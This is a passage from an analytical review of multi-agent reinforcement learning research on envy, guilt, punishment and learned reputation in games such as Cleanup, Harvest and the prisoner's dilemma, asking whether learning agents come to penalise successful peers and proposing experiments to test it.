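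Free riders also earn high rewards in Cleanup, so envious agents target roughly the right agents there. But a fined agent mainly learns to keep away from the punisher. In Harvest, that already means leaving some apples on the trees, whereas in Cleanup it doesn't teach a free rider to clean the river. Guilt gives a clearer signal in Cleanup because when a guilty agent cleans, apples grow for others, which shrinks its lead.

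What agents learn first also matters. In Hughes and colleagues' theoretical account, guilt can sustain cooperation once there are several cooperators, which early learning produces in Cleanup but not in Harvest. Envy works only when there are defectors to punish, and Harvest has them from the start. Hughes and colleagues assume that fines fall mainly on defectors, which might happen because punishers avoid fining other punishers for fear of retaliation. A count of who was actually fined would make the account more convincing.

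Hughes and colleagues also report that in the envious groups, "huge amounts of collective resource are lost to fines". Each hit takes a combined 51 points from the two agents, so the groups' total earnings greatly understate how many apples they ate.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to what E does to A. Two players sat in separate rooms, and one room started with twice as many apples. The player with fewer could press a button that removed the other's remaining apples, but gained nothing by pressing it. Selfish learners didn't press it, but envious ones did. The richer player had neither defected nor helped anyone, so here envy, which had protected the orchard, only destroyed a lucky player's earnings.

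### Mixed results in later tests

Hughes and colleagues present most of their outcomes as graphs, but two later papers give numbers for agents with the same kind of reward. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, and Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each trained such agents as a comparison for a new method. The numbers from the 2023 paper are for agents with guilt only. The table shows the group's total reward, which can be compared within a row but not between rows.

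| Study and game | Agents | Selfish learners | Inequity-averse learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamed and colleagues, Cleanup | 5 | 248 | 964 |
| Mohamed and colleagues, Harvest | 7 | 211 | −1,935 |
| Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi, Cleanup | 5 | 484 | 432 |
| Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi, Harvest | 4 | 622 | 495 |

Guilt nearly quadrupled the total in one version of Cleanup and slightly lowered it in another. The studies used different training set-ups, and Mohamed and colleagues tuned the strength of the aversion, while Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi kept the original value of 0.05. The benefit of guilt evidently depends on these choices.

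The Harvest result of −1,935 is more worrying, because only fines can push the total below zero. If the agents had eaten as much as the selfish learners, it would take about 42 hits per 1,000-step episode to bring the total that low. The 95% interval runs from roughly −6,500 to 2,600, so a few disastrous runs probably account for most of the loss. The game also differed from the original in having seven agents instead of five and letting them see the whole map. Still, an agent that gains by fining whoever is ahead has no reason to stop once the overharvesting has stopped, and with α = 5 a lead of one apple is enough to prompt a fine.

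### Comparing contributions

Some of the same researchers later kept the shape of the formula and changed what the agents compare. In McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, an agent receives its ordinary reward plus

−α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0),

where c is the amount of waste it has cleaned from the river and c̄ is the group's average. Each agent draws its α between 2.4 and 3.0 and its β between 0.16 and 0.20. It therefore strongly dislikes contributing less than average, which might make it unattractive as a partner, and mildly dislikes contributing more, which might let others take advantage of it. If A, B and E have cleaned 9, 4 and 2 units, the average is 5. With α = 2.7 and β = 0.18, the social term takes 0.72 from A, 2.7 from B and 8.1 from E.

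McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents in each of two versions of Cleanup. Players could tell each other apart and know who had cleaned how much in the identifiable version, but mostly not in the anonymous one. The researchers then had 120 people play seven episodes of each version in groups of five.

Among both people and agents, identifiable groups cleaned more and earned more than anonymous ones. Players in identifiable groups were also less inclined to keep to their own stretch of river and more inclined to take turns cleaning, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more. All these differences between identifiable and anonymous groups were significant at p < 0.0001.

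The higher contributions among agents are unsurprising, since the reward takes points from anyone who cleans less than average. The turn-taking is more interesting because no term in the formula rewards it. The agents' results match people's only in direction, though, and the difference in turn-taking was much less clear-cut in the human groups, with an F ratio of 29 compared with 758 for the agents. The match also doesn't prove that reputation motivated people, because making players identifiable also lets them return favours and retaliate against particular people, and either could raise contributions.

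Players could also hand out tickets, which took 4 points from the giver and 40 from the receiver. Suppose E tickets A, the best cleaner. A loses points, but the ticket doesn't change how much A has cleaned, the group's average amount cleaned, or E's penalty for being below that average. The simplest way for E to reduce that penalty is to clean. Under Hughes and colleagues' reward, by contrast, E is penalized for scoring less than A, and a fine directly lowers A's score.

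Under the contribution comparison, E still has one way to gain from attacking A. If tickets discouraged A from cleaning, the average would fall and E would look better by comparison. E would lose 4 points but no reputation, because the record contains only cleaning. People who contributed little seemed to do something like this when they punished generous rivals before an observer chose a partner. The formula also slightly penalizes A for contributing more than average.

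### What happens to an agent that is rich through skill or luck

Suppose A cleans exactly as much as the average agent but finds shorter routes to the apples, or happens to stand where they grow. The payoff comparison makes its neighbours envious and gives them a reason to fine it. It also subtracts a little guilt from A's own reward. The contribution comparison ignores A's wealth altogether. The two schemes treat other kinds of agents differently too:

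| Agent | If agents compare payoffs | If agents compare contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Rich because it never cleans | others envy it and may fine it | loses reward for cleaning too little |
| Rich by skill or luck, cleans an average amount | others envy it and may fine it | no penalty |
| Cleans the most and is rich | others envy it and may fine it | small penalty for cleaning more than average |
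| Cleans the most and is poor | nobody envies it, and richer agents feel guilt | small penalty for cleaning more than average |

Comparing contributions looks clearly better for protecting A, but someone has to define a contribution in advance and count it. Cleaning is easy to count, but in Harvest agents contribute by leaving apples alone, and an agent that leaves an apple to save the patch looks the same as one that hasn't noticed it. Payoffs are available in any game, which is partly why designers like them.

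Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, deliberately made the payoff comparison misleading. In their version of Harvest, five agents earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5, so a high earner that behaved exactly like a low earner would end up three times as rich. The beam removed its target from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it.

With Hughes and colleagues' reward, the low earners fell behind, incurred large envy penalties and stopped moving. The high earners then collected all the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues also tried social value orientation, a related reward that penalises an agent when the ratio between its score and the others' average departs from a target. With this reward, both types of agents fired about equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low earners were aiming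 at the high earners because each hit narrowed the gap in scores.

This is among the clearest signs so far of learning agents penalising success rather than defection. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from how long each type was out of the game, not from a log of who shot whom. However, the experimenters fixed the high earners' reward per apple regardless of how they behaved.

Comparing raw payoffs can make the exploiter look like the victim. In Demir and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, one prisoner has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If he betrays a partner who stays silent, he serves five years and the partner serves three. The betrayer has the worse payoff, so if he is envious, he will want to punish the partner he has just exploited.

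### Repairing the payoff comparison

To fix this, Demir and colleagues judge each agent against its own range of scores. They take an agent's smoothed score, subtract its lowest so far, and divide by the difference between its highest and lowest. On this scale the betrayer in the example above is at 1, the best outcome he can get, and his silent partner is at 0. They also let designers give advantaged agents a stronger social term, and they replace the public scores with estimates that agents pass on to neighbours they can see. In Harvest with unequal rewards, these changes removed the difference in time spent out of the game.

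The rescaling can make a lasting advantage from defection look like natural ability. Suppose A's score has ranged from 0 to 10 and is now 5, while E's has ranged from 0 to 2 and is now 1. Both rescale to 0.5, so E feels no envy. That is the right result if A is simply better at finding apples, but the numbers could be the same if A has been free riding from the start while E cleaned the river.

Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi weight the comparison by how much each neighbour affects an agent's surroundings. A neural network predicts what those surroundings would look like with and without the neighbour. The difference, scaled to between 0 and 1, is the neighbour's impact d. The agent then compares its own score with d · e_j instead of e_j. Total rewards rose to 663 in Cleanup and 686 in Harvest, higher than for either the selfish or the inequity-averse learners in the table above.

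Those gains came from agents that felt only guilt. If agents also feel envy, weighting scores by impact could work against A. In Cleanup, the agents with the largest impact are the ones that clean. Suppose A, a cleaner, and D, a free rider, both have a score of 9, with impacts of 0.9 and 0.2. E has a score of 4 and compares it with 8.1 for A and 1.8 for D, so it envies the cleaner and feels guilty towards the free rider. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi intend envy to make an agent work harder to match those who contribute most, but an agent with a fining beam could fine the cleaner instead.

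Another repair takes future earnings into account. Mohamed and colleagues point out that smoothed payoffs make an agent that has just cleaned the river seem poor, although apples are about to grow for it. A guilty agent that sees this gap may stop eating, and when they made guilt strong, the whole group harvested nothing. Their alternative adds an estimate of what the other agent can expect to earn from its present position. The agents also estimate each other's rewards from what they can observe, without access to the true figures. Cleanup groups then earned 1,353 instead of 964, and the poorest agent earned 252 instead of 96. But when agents could see only part of the map, the estimates of future earnings created false gaps, and cooperation collapsed. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also treats Hughes and colleagues' reward as a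 backward-looking baseline and, by Mohamed and colleagues' account, applies its own mix of altruism and fairness to expected future returns.

Mohamed and colleagues also tried something close to a built-in penalty for success. In their Escape Room game with five agents, at least three must pull a lever, losing 1 point each, before anyone at the door can leave and earn 10. Without further help, the same two agents left every time while the same three pulled the lever. The researchers therefore gave each agent a "standing ledger", a running average of what everyone has earned over many episodes. An agent that has been ahead discounts its own gains. If two agents have averaged 10 and the other three −1, each of the two discounts its gains by about 38% at standard strength, so its next 10 points count as roughly 6.

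In one such group, the agents began to share the lever, and even the worst-off agent went from losing 1 point per episode on average to gaining 1.3. The group's total fell from 17 to about 13 because the agents had no signal showing whose turn it was, and the wrong number of them often pulled the lever. No agent has to attack another under this scheme, so none loses points to fines.

When the discount applied from the start of training, it reduced the gains of the first agent that earned anything, and cooperation never formed. Mohamed and colleagues therefore apply it only after some agent has averaged more than 2 points per episode.

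## Learning agents with public scores and the power to punish

In Dasgupta and Musolesi's simulation, every punishment changes the punisher's public score, which agents use to choose partners. Fining a neighbour did not damage the reputation of any learner in the previous section. The agents' rewards in this simulation contain no term for envy or guilt, so an agent that keeps punishing either gains by it, directly or through its reputation, or hasn't yet learned that it doesn't.

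### One round of the game

Five identical agents play 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. They use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the values that an ordinary Q-learner keeps in a table. Each agent has one network for picking partners, one for playing and one for punishing.

At the start of an episode, each agent looks at all the reputations and picks a partner, who can't refuse. An agent that several others pick plays more games and has more chances to earn. Each pair then plays a prisoner's dilemma in every round. In the 2023 preprint, Dasgupta and Musolesi set the payoffs at 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner. These are the payoffs of the two-sided donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus one point for everyone. Whatever its partner does, an agent earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. The calculations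 below use these values.

Punishment follows immediately. Under direct punishment, each player decides whether to punish its partner. Under third-party punishment, the computer draws two uninvolved agents, and each judges one of the players. Dasgupta and Musolesi tested direct punishment, third-party punishment and both together, each with and without partner selection, and ran every version 20 times.

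Agents gain 1 point of reputation by cooperating and lose 1 by defecting. Punishing takes 10 points of payoff from the punisher and 3 from the target. An agent that punishes a defector also receives a reward of 7 in one scheme and 12 in the other. The table shows the net effects.

| Act | Punisher's reputation | Punisher's payoff, reward of 7 | Punisher's payoff, reward of 12 | Target's payoff | Target's reputation |
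|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes a defector (just) | +2 | −3 | +2 | −3 | no change |
| Punishes a cooperator (unjust) | −3 | −10 | −10 | −3 | no change |

This scoring doesn't always separate helpful agents from unhelpful ones. A defector that punishes another defector loses 1 and gains 2, so its reputation rises as fast as that of a cooperator that punishes no one.

Reputations also never fade. An agent plays 20 games per episode on average, so one that always cooperates gains about 2,000 points in 100 episodes. It can make up for an unjust punishment by cooperating three times. When Dasgupta and Musolesi left punishment out of the score, populations with third-party punishment and partner selection ended up cooperating about as much as before. Losing 10 points of payoff therefore probably deters agents from punishing cooperators much more than losing reputation does.

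### Paying agents to punish

No version of the simulation reached cooperation with a reward of 7, but all six reached high levels of cooperation with a reward of 12. At the lower reward, the agents never learned to punish, and they ended up defecting even when they could see reputations and choose partners. The comparison between rewards comes from the 2025 journal version, because the preprint tested only the higher one. Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that reputation and partner selection are not enough to stop learning agents from leaving the punishing to others.

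A good reputation could have been valuable, because one extra pick brings an agent ten more games, which are worth 30 points if both players cooperate. But punishing is an inefficient way to build one. An agent that cooperates instead of defecting ends up 2 reputation points higher and gives up 1 point of payoff. With the lower reward, an agent that punishes a defector gives up 3 points of payoff for the same gain in reputation. The punishing network would also have trouble learning of any benefit, because its input contains no reputations and the extra games come only in later episodes.

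Punishing takes 10 points from the punisher. One reward is larger than this and the other is smaller, so the learners punished only when it gained them points immediately. They did not treat reputation as worth 3 points, but this doesn't show that reputation never motivates punishment. A reward of 9.5 would better test whether reputation can make up for a small loss.

Dasgupta and Musolesi compare the reward of 12 to legal systems that let punishers take an offender's property. They took the idea from research on food taboos. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) had learning agents forage for berries, one type of which was poisonous. When an agent ate a poisonous berry, the other agents saw it change colour. An agent that fired a punishing beam lost 20 points, and its target lost 35. If the target had the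 telltale colour, the shooter received the 35 points the target lost.

In the berry game, the punisher's whole reward comes from the offender. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's simulation, the offender loses 3 points and the punisher receives 12, so at least 9 points come from outside the group. This affects comparisons of total rewards, because a just punishment lowers the group's total by only 1 point with the outside points but would lower it by 13 without them.

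Oddly, the payment also lets third parties benefit from other agents' defections. A third party can earn 2 if the stranger it judges has defected, but nothing if the stranger has cooperated.

### How punishing cooperators delays cooperation

Punishment can make cooperation worthwhile only if it falls mainly on defectors. Let x be the probability that an agent suffers punishment after defecting, and y the probability after cooperating. Defecting gains 1 and each punishment takes 3, so within a round an agent does better to cooperate if

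3(x − y) > 1, or x − y > 1/3.

The number of punishments is irrelevant here. If agents punish everyone, x and y are both 1, and defecting still gains an agent 1.

Learners start out in roughly this situation, because at first they choose a random action about 89% of the time and so punish cooperators and defectors alike. Under direct punishment with the higher reward, this early phase was long. After about episode 140, just punishment began to rise, and by about episode 265 the agents that punished were punishing only defectors. Cooperation took off around episode 350. The condition predicts this order, because an agent has little reason to cooperate until the others have learned whom to punish.

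High levels of defection probably helped the agents learn this. An agent that punishes regardless of what its target did earns 2 from each defector and loses 10 on each cooperator, so it breaks even when five sixths of its targets defect. Above that share, even an agent that can't yet tell defectors from cooperators gains on average by punishing, and it gets plenty of practice.

About 10% of agents were still defecting at the end under direct punishment. Dasgupta and Musolesi think the pressure to cooperate eased as punishment became rare. This explanation is incomplete, because a would-be defector should care about its own chance of being punished, not the group's total number of punishments. If agents reliably punished every defector, the pressure would stay the same however few defectors there were. The agents must therefore have left some defectors unpunished, which is possible even if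 every punishment they carried out was just.

Third-party populations began cooperating much sooner, since more of their early punishments fell on defectors. But they never stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest this is because defectors became rare before all the agents had seen enough examples of profitable punishment. In support of this, Köster and colleagues found that when they added a taboo on a harmless berry, agents learned to punish and to obey more quickly and reliably, apparently because the taboo gave them more offenders to practise on.

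By the same reasoning, a rule against being ahead might help agents learn to punish, because it would regularly give them targets. But it would be a far more harmful rule to practise on. An agent can easily avoid one type of berry out of 24, but to stay out of the lead, it may have to stop helping others.

The figures for unjust punishment need some care because Dasgupta and Musolesi report the share of punishments that hit defectors, which falls automatically as cooperation spreads. In a population that cooperates 95% of the time, an agent that punishes at random will hit cooperators 19 times out of 20 without targeting them.

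The other is exploration. The punishing network never explores less than 20% of the time, compared with 1% for the playing network. If it picks each action with equal probability when exploring, an agent that has learned never to punish cooperators will still punish one in ten of them. This could explain much of the unjust punishment that persists in third-party populations, but it is hard to reconcile with the results for direct punishment. With 10% defectors, exploration at that rate would produce about as many unjust punishments as just ones, while Dasgupta and Musolesi report that practically all were just. Their code is public, so someone could settle this by counting deliberate and random punishments separately.

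In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, agents explore less when their reputations are high, so they avoid losing reputation through random defections. Agents with low reputations explore more, which gives them chances to recover by cooperating.

### More cooperation and less reward

The versions that produced the most cooperation did not produce the highest total reward:

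| Who may punish | Final cooperation | Final total reward | Unjust punishment at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner | lowest, around 90% | highest | almost none |
| Uninvolved agents | higher | in between | continues |
| Both | highest, and reached soonest | lowest | continues, with twice as many opportunities |

The payoffs explain the reversal. Cooperating instead of defecting raises the pair's total by 2, while punishing a cooperator lowers the group's total by 13. If third-party punishment raises cooperation by five percentage points, the gain is 0.1 per agent per game. One unjust punishment in every 130 judgements is enough to cancel that gain.

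A study that reported only cooperation would therefore rank these arrangements in the wrong order for anyone who cares how well the agents do. It could also miss penalties for success if leaders kept cooperating despite them.

Partner selection had smaller effects. All populations that could choose partners learned to pick cooperators nearly every time. Under direct punishment, partner selection raised final cooperation and smoothed out the cycles of free riding and punishment that appeared after episode 750. It slightly slowed the other two arrangements, perhaps because the agents had more to learn.

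Dasgupta and Musolesi also suggest that agents competing for partners might punish rivals to look better by comparison, as people did in Pleasant and Barclay's experiment. Among Dasgupta and Musolesi's own agents, partner selection instead increased the share of punishment that was just. This is weak evidence against such rivalry, because these agents had nothing to gain from attacking a competitor.

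### Why attacking a leader can't pay here

If E punishes A after A has cooperated, E falls further behind in payoff. E's reputation also drops by 3 while A's stays the same, so A looks better relative to E the next time the others choose partners.

Even strong envy would not make up for this. If we ignore any loss of reputation, E will punish A only if 3λ is greater than 10, where λ again measures E's envy. So λ must be above 3.3, ten times the value that was enough for Dawes and colleagues' students to buy negative tokens. An agent with Hughes and colleagues' reward wouldn't punish A either, because its reward falls as the gap between them grows, and punishing A widens the gap.

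E can't target A either, because punishers see only the two players' last actions. These actions can combine in four ways, and an agent can learn whether to punish in each case. For example, it could learn to punish anyone who defected against a cooperator, but it can't learn to treat A differently from any other cooperator whose partner acted the same way.

In principle, E could still gain indirectly. If enough punishment taught A to defect, A's reputation would fall, and some of the others might pick E instead. But E would have to punish A many times at 10 points each, and because it can't single A out, it would also punish other cooperators, teaching its potential partners to defect too.

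Unjust punishment, as Dasgupta and Musolesi use the term, is therefore a different behaviour from E's. In their simulation it consists of random exploration and habits that agents have not yet unlearned. Its decline under direct punishment shows that agents stop punishing cooperators when doing so brings them only losses, but not that they would leave a leader alone if they could profit from its fall.

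### Letting punishers see reputations

As the first section mentioned, cooperation fell when Dasgupta and Musolesi let punishers see reputations. They tested this in an appendix, using populations that already chose partners by reputation. They added reputations to the input of the playing network, the punishing network, both or neither. The drop occurred under both direct and third-party punishment.

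Giving reputations to the playing network led to the most cooperation under third-party punishment but lowered cooperation under direct punishment. Cooperation was lowest when both networks received reputations under direct punishment.

Dasgupta and Musolesi interpret their results to mean that punishment works better as a response to current actions than to past behaviour, but they did not test this. They also say that access to reputations makes it harder for agents to learn to punish justly. They don't report whether the agents punished high scorers, low scorers or everyone.

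The condition x − y > 1/3 shows how their interpretation could work. Cooperating or defecting once changes an agent's reputation by only one point, and its total may be in the thousands. If punishers decide mainly by reputation, an agent's latest action barely changes its chance of being punished, so x and y are nearly equal. Agents then gain by defecting, whichever reputations the punishers target.

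This still doesn't explain why the agents would rely on reputations. The reward of 12 depends only on the target's last action, which the punishing network already had as an input, so a competent learner would ignore the additional numbers. The most likely explanation is that the agents failed to learn to ignore them. A small network that receives lifetime totals alongside actions coded as 0 or 1 may have trouble picking out the last action, especially since Dasgupta and Musolesi used the same training settings in all their experiments. Large numbers can't be the whole problem, because the playing network handled them under third-party punishment.

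The other possibility, that agents made a habit of punishing high scorers, is the least likely, because they would gain nothing in the simulation from punishing one that had just cooperated. To rule it out, an experimenter would need to record each target's rank and compare how often agents punished high-ranking and low-ranking cooperators.

### Turning the simulation into a test

The simulation already has much of what a test of penalties for success needs, including competition for partners. The agents make only five picks per episode in total, so every pick that goes to A is one that E can't have. The changes proposed below are meant to complete the test.

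The most important change is to let punishment lower the target's reputation by some amount d. E loses 3 reputation points when it punishes a cooperator, so punishing A narrows the gap between them only if d is greater than 3. If d is smaller, the attack hurts E's standing more than A's and mostly benefits B.

Suppose d = 6 and E trails A by 5 points, with everyone else well behind. If E punishes A twice, E leads by 1 point but loses 20 points of payoff. If B, C and D then pick E instead of A, E plays 30 more games in the next episode, worth up to 90 points. So even at the original 10 points per punishment, an agent without envy could profit from attacking the leader. Experimenters could vary d from 0 to 6 and see whether attacks on leaders become common once d passes 3.

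Several other changes would be necessary:

- Reputations should cover only recent behaviour, perhaps the last 20 games. With lifetime totals, a leader may be thousands of points ahead, and neither the attack nor the loss of 3 would matter.
- Punishers should see the target's rank from 1 to 5 as well as the last actions. Ranks don't grow over time, so the network would have less trouble using them.
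- The punishing network should learn from what the agent earns in later episodes. Otherwise it would register the 10 points it loses but never the extra games.
- Experimenters should switch off exploration when they measure who punishes whom.

The test also has to separate punishment for success from punishment for conduct. At the start of each episode, the computer could add a bonus to one randomly chosen agent's reputation, much as Dawes and colleagues gave students random incomes. If agents punish this agent more often than others that took the same actions, they are punishing it for its lead. In other runs, the computer could add the bonus to the agent's payoff instead and show payoffs to the punishers. A self-interested agent that benefits from being picked should punish only the leader in reputation, while an agent with an envious reward should also punish the richest, provided that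 the target loses more than the punisher. Köster and colleagues' amounts would meet that condition, with the punisher losing 20 and the target losing 35.

The effect on the punisher's own reputation should vary too. Observers could subtract 3 points for punishing a cooperating leader, ignore the punishment, or reward it with 2 points as if the leader had defected. If they ignore it, any d above zero brings E closer to A. If they reward it, E gains on everyone, and even agents far from the top have a reason to punish the leader.

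Direct punishment with random partners would serve as a control, because reputations don't affect anyone's partners or play in that version. Agents that count only their own payoff should then stop attacking leaders, whatever the value of d. If they continued, the most likely cause would be a fault in how they learn.

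## Agents that must learn what a reputation means

Dasgupta and Musolesi decided how much each act added to an agent's score in their simulation, so a norm against success could appear only if they wrote one in. Such a norm could appear without being written in if agents also learned how to rate one another. Learning to rate is harder, because a rating has no effect until other agents act on it.

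Anastassacos and colleagues divide the task into two coordination problems. Agents have to agree on how to treat a partner with a given reputation, and on which conduct earns which reputation. In their simulation, "good" and "bad" are only names for the labels 1 and 0. Under stern judging, a population that helps partners labelled 1 and refuses those labelled 0 cooperates fully, and so does a population that does the reverse. In the reverse case, an agent that helps a 0 becomes a 0, so everyone ends up with that label and gets help. Cooperation fails when agents split between the two readings or ignore the labels.

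### Why the learners stop helping

The value of a good label depends on how other agents respond to it. Let d be the probability that they help a partner labelled good, minus the probability that they help one labelled bad. An agent that helps a good partner gives up c now and can expect d·b more at its next encounter, which it discounts by γ. Helping is therefore worthwhile if

γdb > c.

This condition follows from the rules of the game and does not appear in the paper. With γ = 0.99 and b five times c, the minimum d is just over 0.2. But learners start out acting roughly at random, so d is close to zero and each of them gains by refusing. Once they all refuse everyone, d stays at zero. It is also zero if half of the agents read the labels one way and half the other.

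Anastassacos and colleagues ran ten Q-learners for 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters. A central assessor labelled the agents by stern judging and made one mistake per thousand labels. When b was 5c, the agents cooperated barely more than under a control norm that labelled everybody bad, whereas evolutionary models of a population of ten predict 70–75% cooperation under stern judging. When b was 10c, the agents reached about 40% cooperation.

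This control is useful because Q-learners can cooperate for reasons unrelated to reputation. Geng and colleagues show that learners that explore too little can keep helping in a one-shot game, even though refusing always brings a higher reward.

Geng and colleagues also derive that all of the leading eight norms can sustain cooperation among learners if agents almost always see each other's reputations and γ > c/b. Anastassacos and colleagues' learners easily met the second condition, since γ was 0.99 and c/b was 0.2, so cooperation could have lasted if they had ever reached it.

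Cooperation may have been harder to reach because of what the agents could observe. A Q-learner credits an action with later rewards only through the next situation, s′. If the situation includes the agent's own reputation, the agent can learn that helping leads others to help it. If it includes only the partner's reputation, s′ is the label of the next random partner, which the agent's last action barely affects. The learned value of helping then reflects the loss of c and almost none of the benefit. Anastassacos and colleagues describe their agents' situations as partners' reputations, but their list of possible strategies also uses the agent's own reputation, so it is unclear how far this explains their result.

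### Fixed agents and imagined encounters

Anastassacos and colleagues then replaced some learners with fixed agents that always help good partners and refuse bad ones. When b was 5c, cooperation jumped once fixed agents made up 20% of the population, and the same share was enough in populations of other sizes. The condition above gives almost the same share. In a group of ten with two fixed agents, a learner meets one of them in two out of nine encounters, so d is about 0.22 even if the other learners ignore labels. With one fixed agent, d is 0.11, which is too low.

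The learners adopted the fixed agents' reading of the labels, and the reverse reading disappeared. They also learned to refuse to cooperate with bad partners, as stern judging requires.

Another remedy was to let each agent imagine an encounter with a copy of itself. The agent then learns from the reward

R = αU + (1 − α)S,

where U is its payoff from the real encounter and S its payoff from the imagined one. An agent that refuses its copy gets 0 in the imagined encounter, while one that helps gets b − c. This made nearly 90% of the learned strategies depend on reputation, but cooperation rose to only 75%, because the agents sometimes disagreed about which label deserved help. With 5% fixed agents as well, and α at 0.6, cooperation was at least 90%. (The paper's text treats a high α as more introspection, whereas the formula gives S less weight as α rises. It is therefore unclear whether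 0.6 puts more weight on real or imagined payoffs.)

The hardest version has no central assessor. After each encounter, a random third agent labels both players and gets no reward for doing so. The learners soon refused to cooperate with anyone, so the labels carried no information. Even when half the population were fixed agents, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time. Adding imagined encounters raised this to 80%.

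In about three quarters of these successful cases, the agents settled on image scoring, which does not distinguish justified refusal from defection. Anastassacos and colleagues call this outcome a stable equilibrium. That seems doubtful for agents that count only their real payoffs, because image scoring gives them a reason to help bad partners too. The fixed agents and imagined encounters may keep the other agents helping only good partners.

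### LR2: ratings that change what an agent learns from

*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents a method called Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2). LR2 agents' rewards depend on their ratings by design, so the agents don't have to discover that a high rating is desirable.

In the main experiments, 400 agents sit on a square grid and play a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours. If both agents in a pair help, each gets 1, and if both refuse, each gets 0. If only one helps, the refuser gets T and the helper usually gets −0.33. Each agent sees its own reputation and its neighbours' reputations, then chooses one action towards all four, so it can't help one neighbour and refuse another.

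The neighbours then rate the agent between 0 and 1, and a running average of their ratings becomes its reputation P. The agent learns from

[β + (1 − β)P] × payoff.

With β = 0.5 and T = 1.3, an agent that helps four helpful neighbours has a payoff of 4, and with P = 1 it also learns from a reward of 4. If it refused them, its payoff would be 5.2, but with P = 0 it would learn from a reward of only 2.6. A bad rating in LR2 therefore makes an agent less likely to repeat what it did, without reducing its payoff.

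Raters learn too. After the agents have adjusted their play, each rater observes how its neighbours now behave and changes its ratings in the direction that would have brought it more reward. To do this, it compares the reward it gets from each neighbour with the average across its neighbours. Suppose E helps, and gets 1 each from A, B and C but −0.33 from D. The average is 0.67, so A, B and C are each 0.33 above it and D is 1 below. The published formula adds these differences together, which always gives zero, but the public code presumably uses them separately. Raters also lose reward for disagreeing with an agent's other neighbours. A little of this pressure to conform raised cooperation, but too much lowered it.

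By the end of training, refusers had average reputations below 0.1, while helpers averaged about 0.75 even in the hardest setting reported. The agents had thus learned something close to image scoring. Each agent takes the same action towards all its neighbours and so can't refuse only defectors, which means LR2's results can't show whether raters would have excused such a refusal.

Cooperation also depended on nearly all agents caring about their reputations. At T = 1.3 and β = 0.6, it fell from 82% to 35% when 10% of the agents ignored their reputations, and to zero when 30% did. Cooperation was also close to zero when agents had eight neighbours instead of four.

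### The same norms in two settings

What LR2's raters learned is easier to judge when compared with norms that experimenters impose. The LR2 study tested imposed norms on the grid, and *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) tested them with 500 Q-learners that met random partners. The table also includes shunning, under which an agent earns a good reputation only by helping a good recipient.

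| Norm | Random partners (Chiva Gil) | Grid, T = 1.30 | Grid, T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | collapses into refusal | 80% | 11% |
| Simple standing | reaches cooperation | 52% | 37% |
| Stern judging | reaches cooperation | 0% | 0% |
| Shunning | collapses into refusal | 3% | 0% |
| LR2's learned ratings | not tested | 82% | 15% |

LR2's figures are within five percentage points of image scoring's at all four values of T in the study, which supports the view that LR2's raters had mostly rediscovered image scoring. Simple standing, a fixed norm, did better than LR2 at T = 1.37, although LR2 reached 92% there when the experimenters gave reputation more weight in the reward.

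The norms rank in nearly opposite orders in the two settings. A likely reason is that an agent on the grid must take the same action toward all its neighbours. If two neighbours are good and two are bad, half of what the agent does counts as bad under stern judging, whichever action it picks. Under image scoring, the action is judged the same way toward every neighbour. With random partners, an agent chooses an action for each encounter, so it can earn a good reputation every time by treating each partner as stern judging requires.

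Chiva Gil's agents also had to learn whom to refuse, whereas Geng and colleagues' learners refused bad recipients automatically. Under image scoring, Chiva Gil's agents ended up refusing everyone. Under stern judging and simple standing, they learned to help good partners and refuse bad ones, and they did so without fixed agents or imagined encounters.

Discriminating agents and defectors competed at first in these populations, and cooperation spread quickly once there were enough discriminators. It took fewer discriminators under stern judging than under simple standing. The condition γdb > c implies such a tipping point, because each new discriminator raises d for everyone else.

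These results are much more encouraging than those of Anastassacos and colleagues, and Chiva Gil attributes the difference to the learning algorithm and to what agents observe. His agents see their own reputations as well as their partners'. Adjusting for how often an agent has faced a situation also helped, as did noisier updates. Geng and colleagues similarly found that when agents learned from smaller batches of encounters, chance fluctuations moved them out of mutual refusal sooner. Chiva Gil's results are preliminary and come from a doctoral project, and the published abstract shows most of them only as curves.

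### COOPER: learning to rate and to act together

LR2 still tells agents that a high rating is good. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove that assumption. They also point out a side effect of multiplying payoffs by reputation. With β = 0.5, a helper that gets nothing in return learns from its full loss if P = 1 but from only half of it if P = 0, so a good reputation makes unrequited help look worse. (It also magnifies the gains from mutual help.)

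In Song and colleagues' method, COOPER, each agent keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. At each step it does three things:

1. It blends its own scores with those that its neighbours in a social network report.
2. It decides whether to help its partner, based on the partner's blended score and on how others seem to rate the agent itself.
3. It updates the partner's score from their last two encounters.

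Agents learn all three from their payoffs in the game and a small bonus for varying their actions. During training, the computer feeds the updated score back into the decision from step 2. If a different score would have led to a better decision, training adjusts both the scoring and the decision rule. Raters therefore learn to give scores that are useful to themselves, whether or not their partners learn anything from them.

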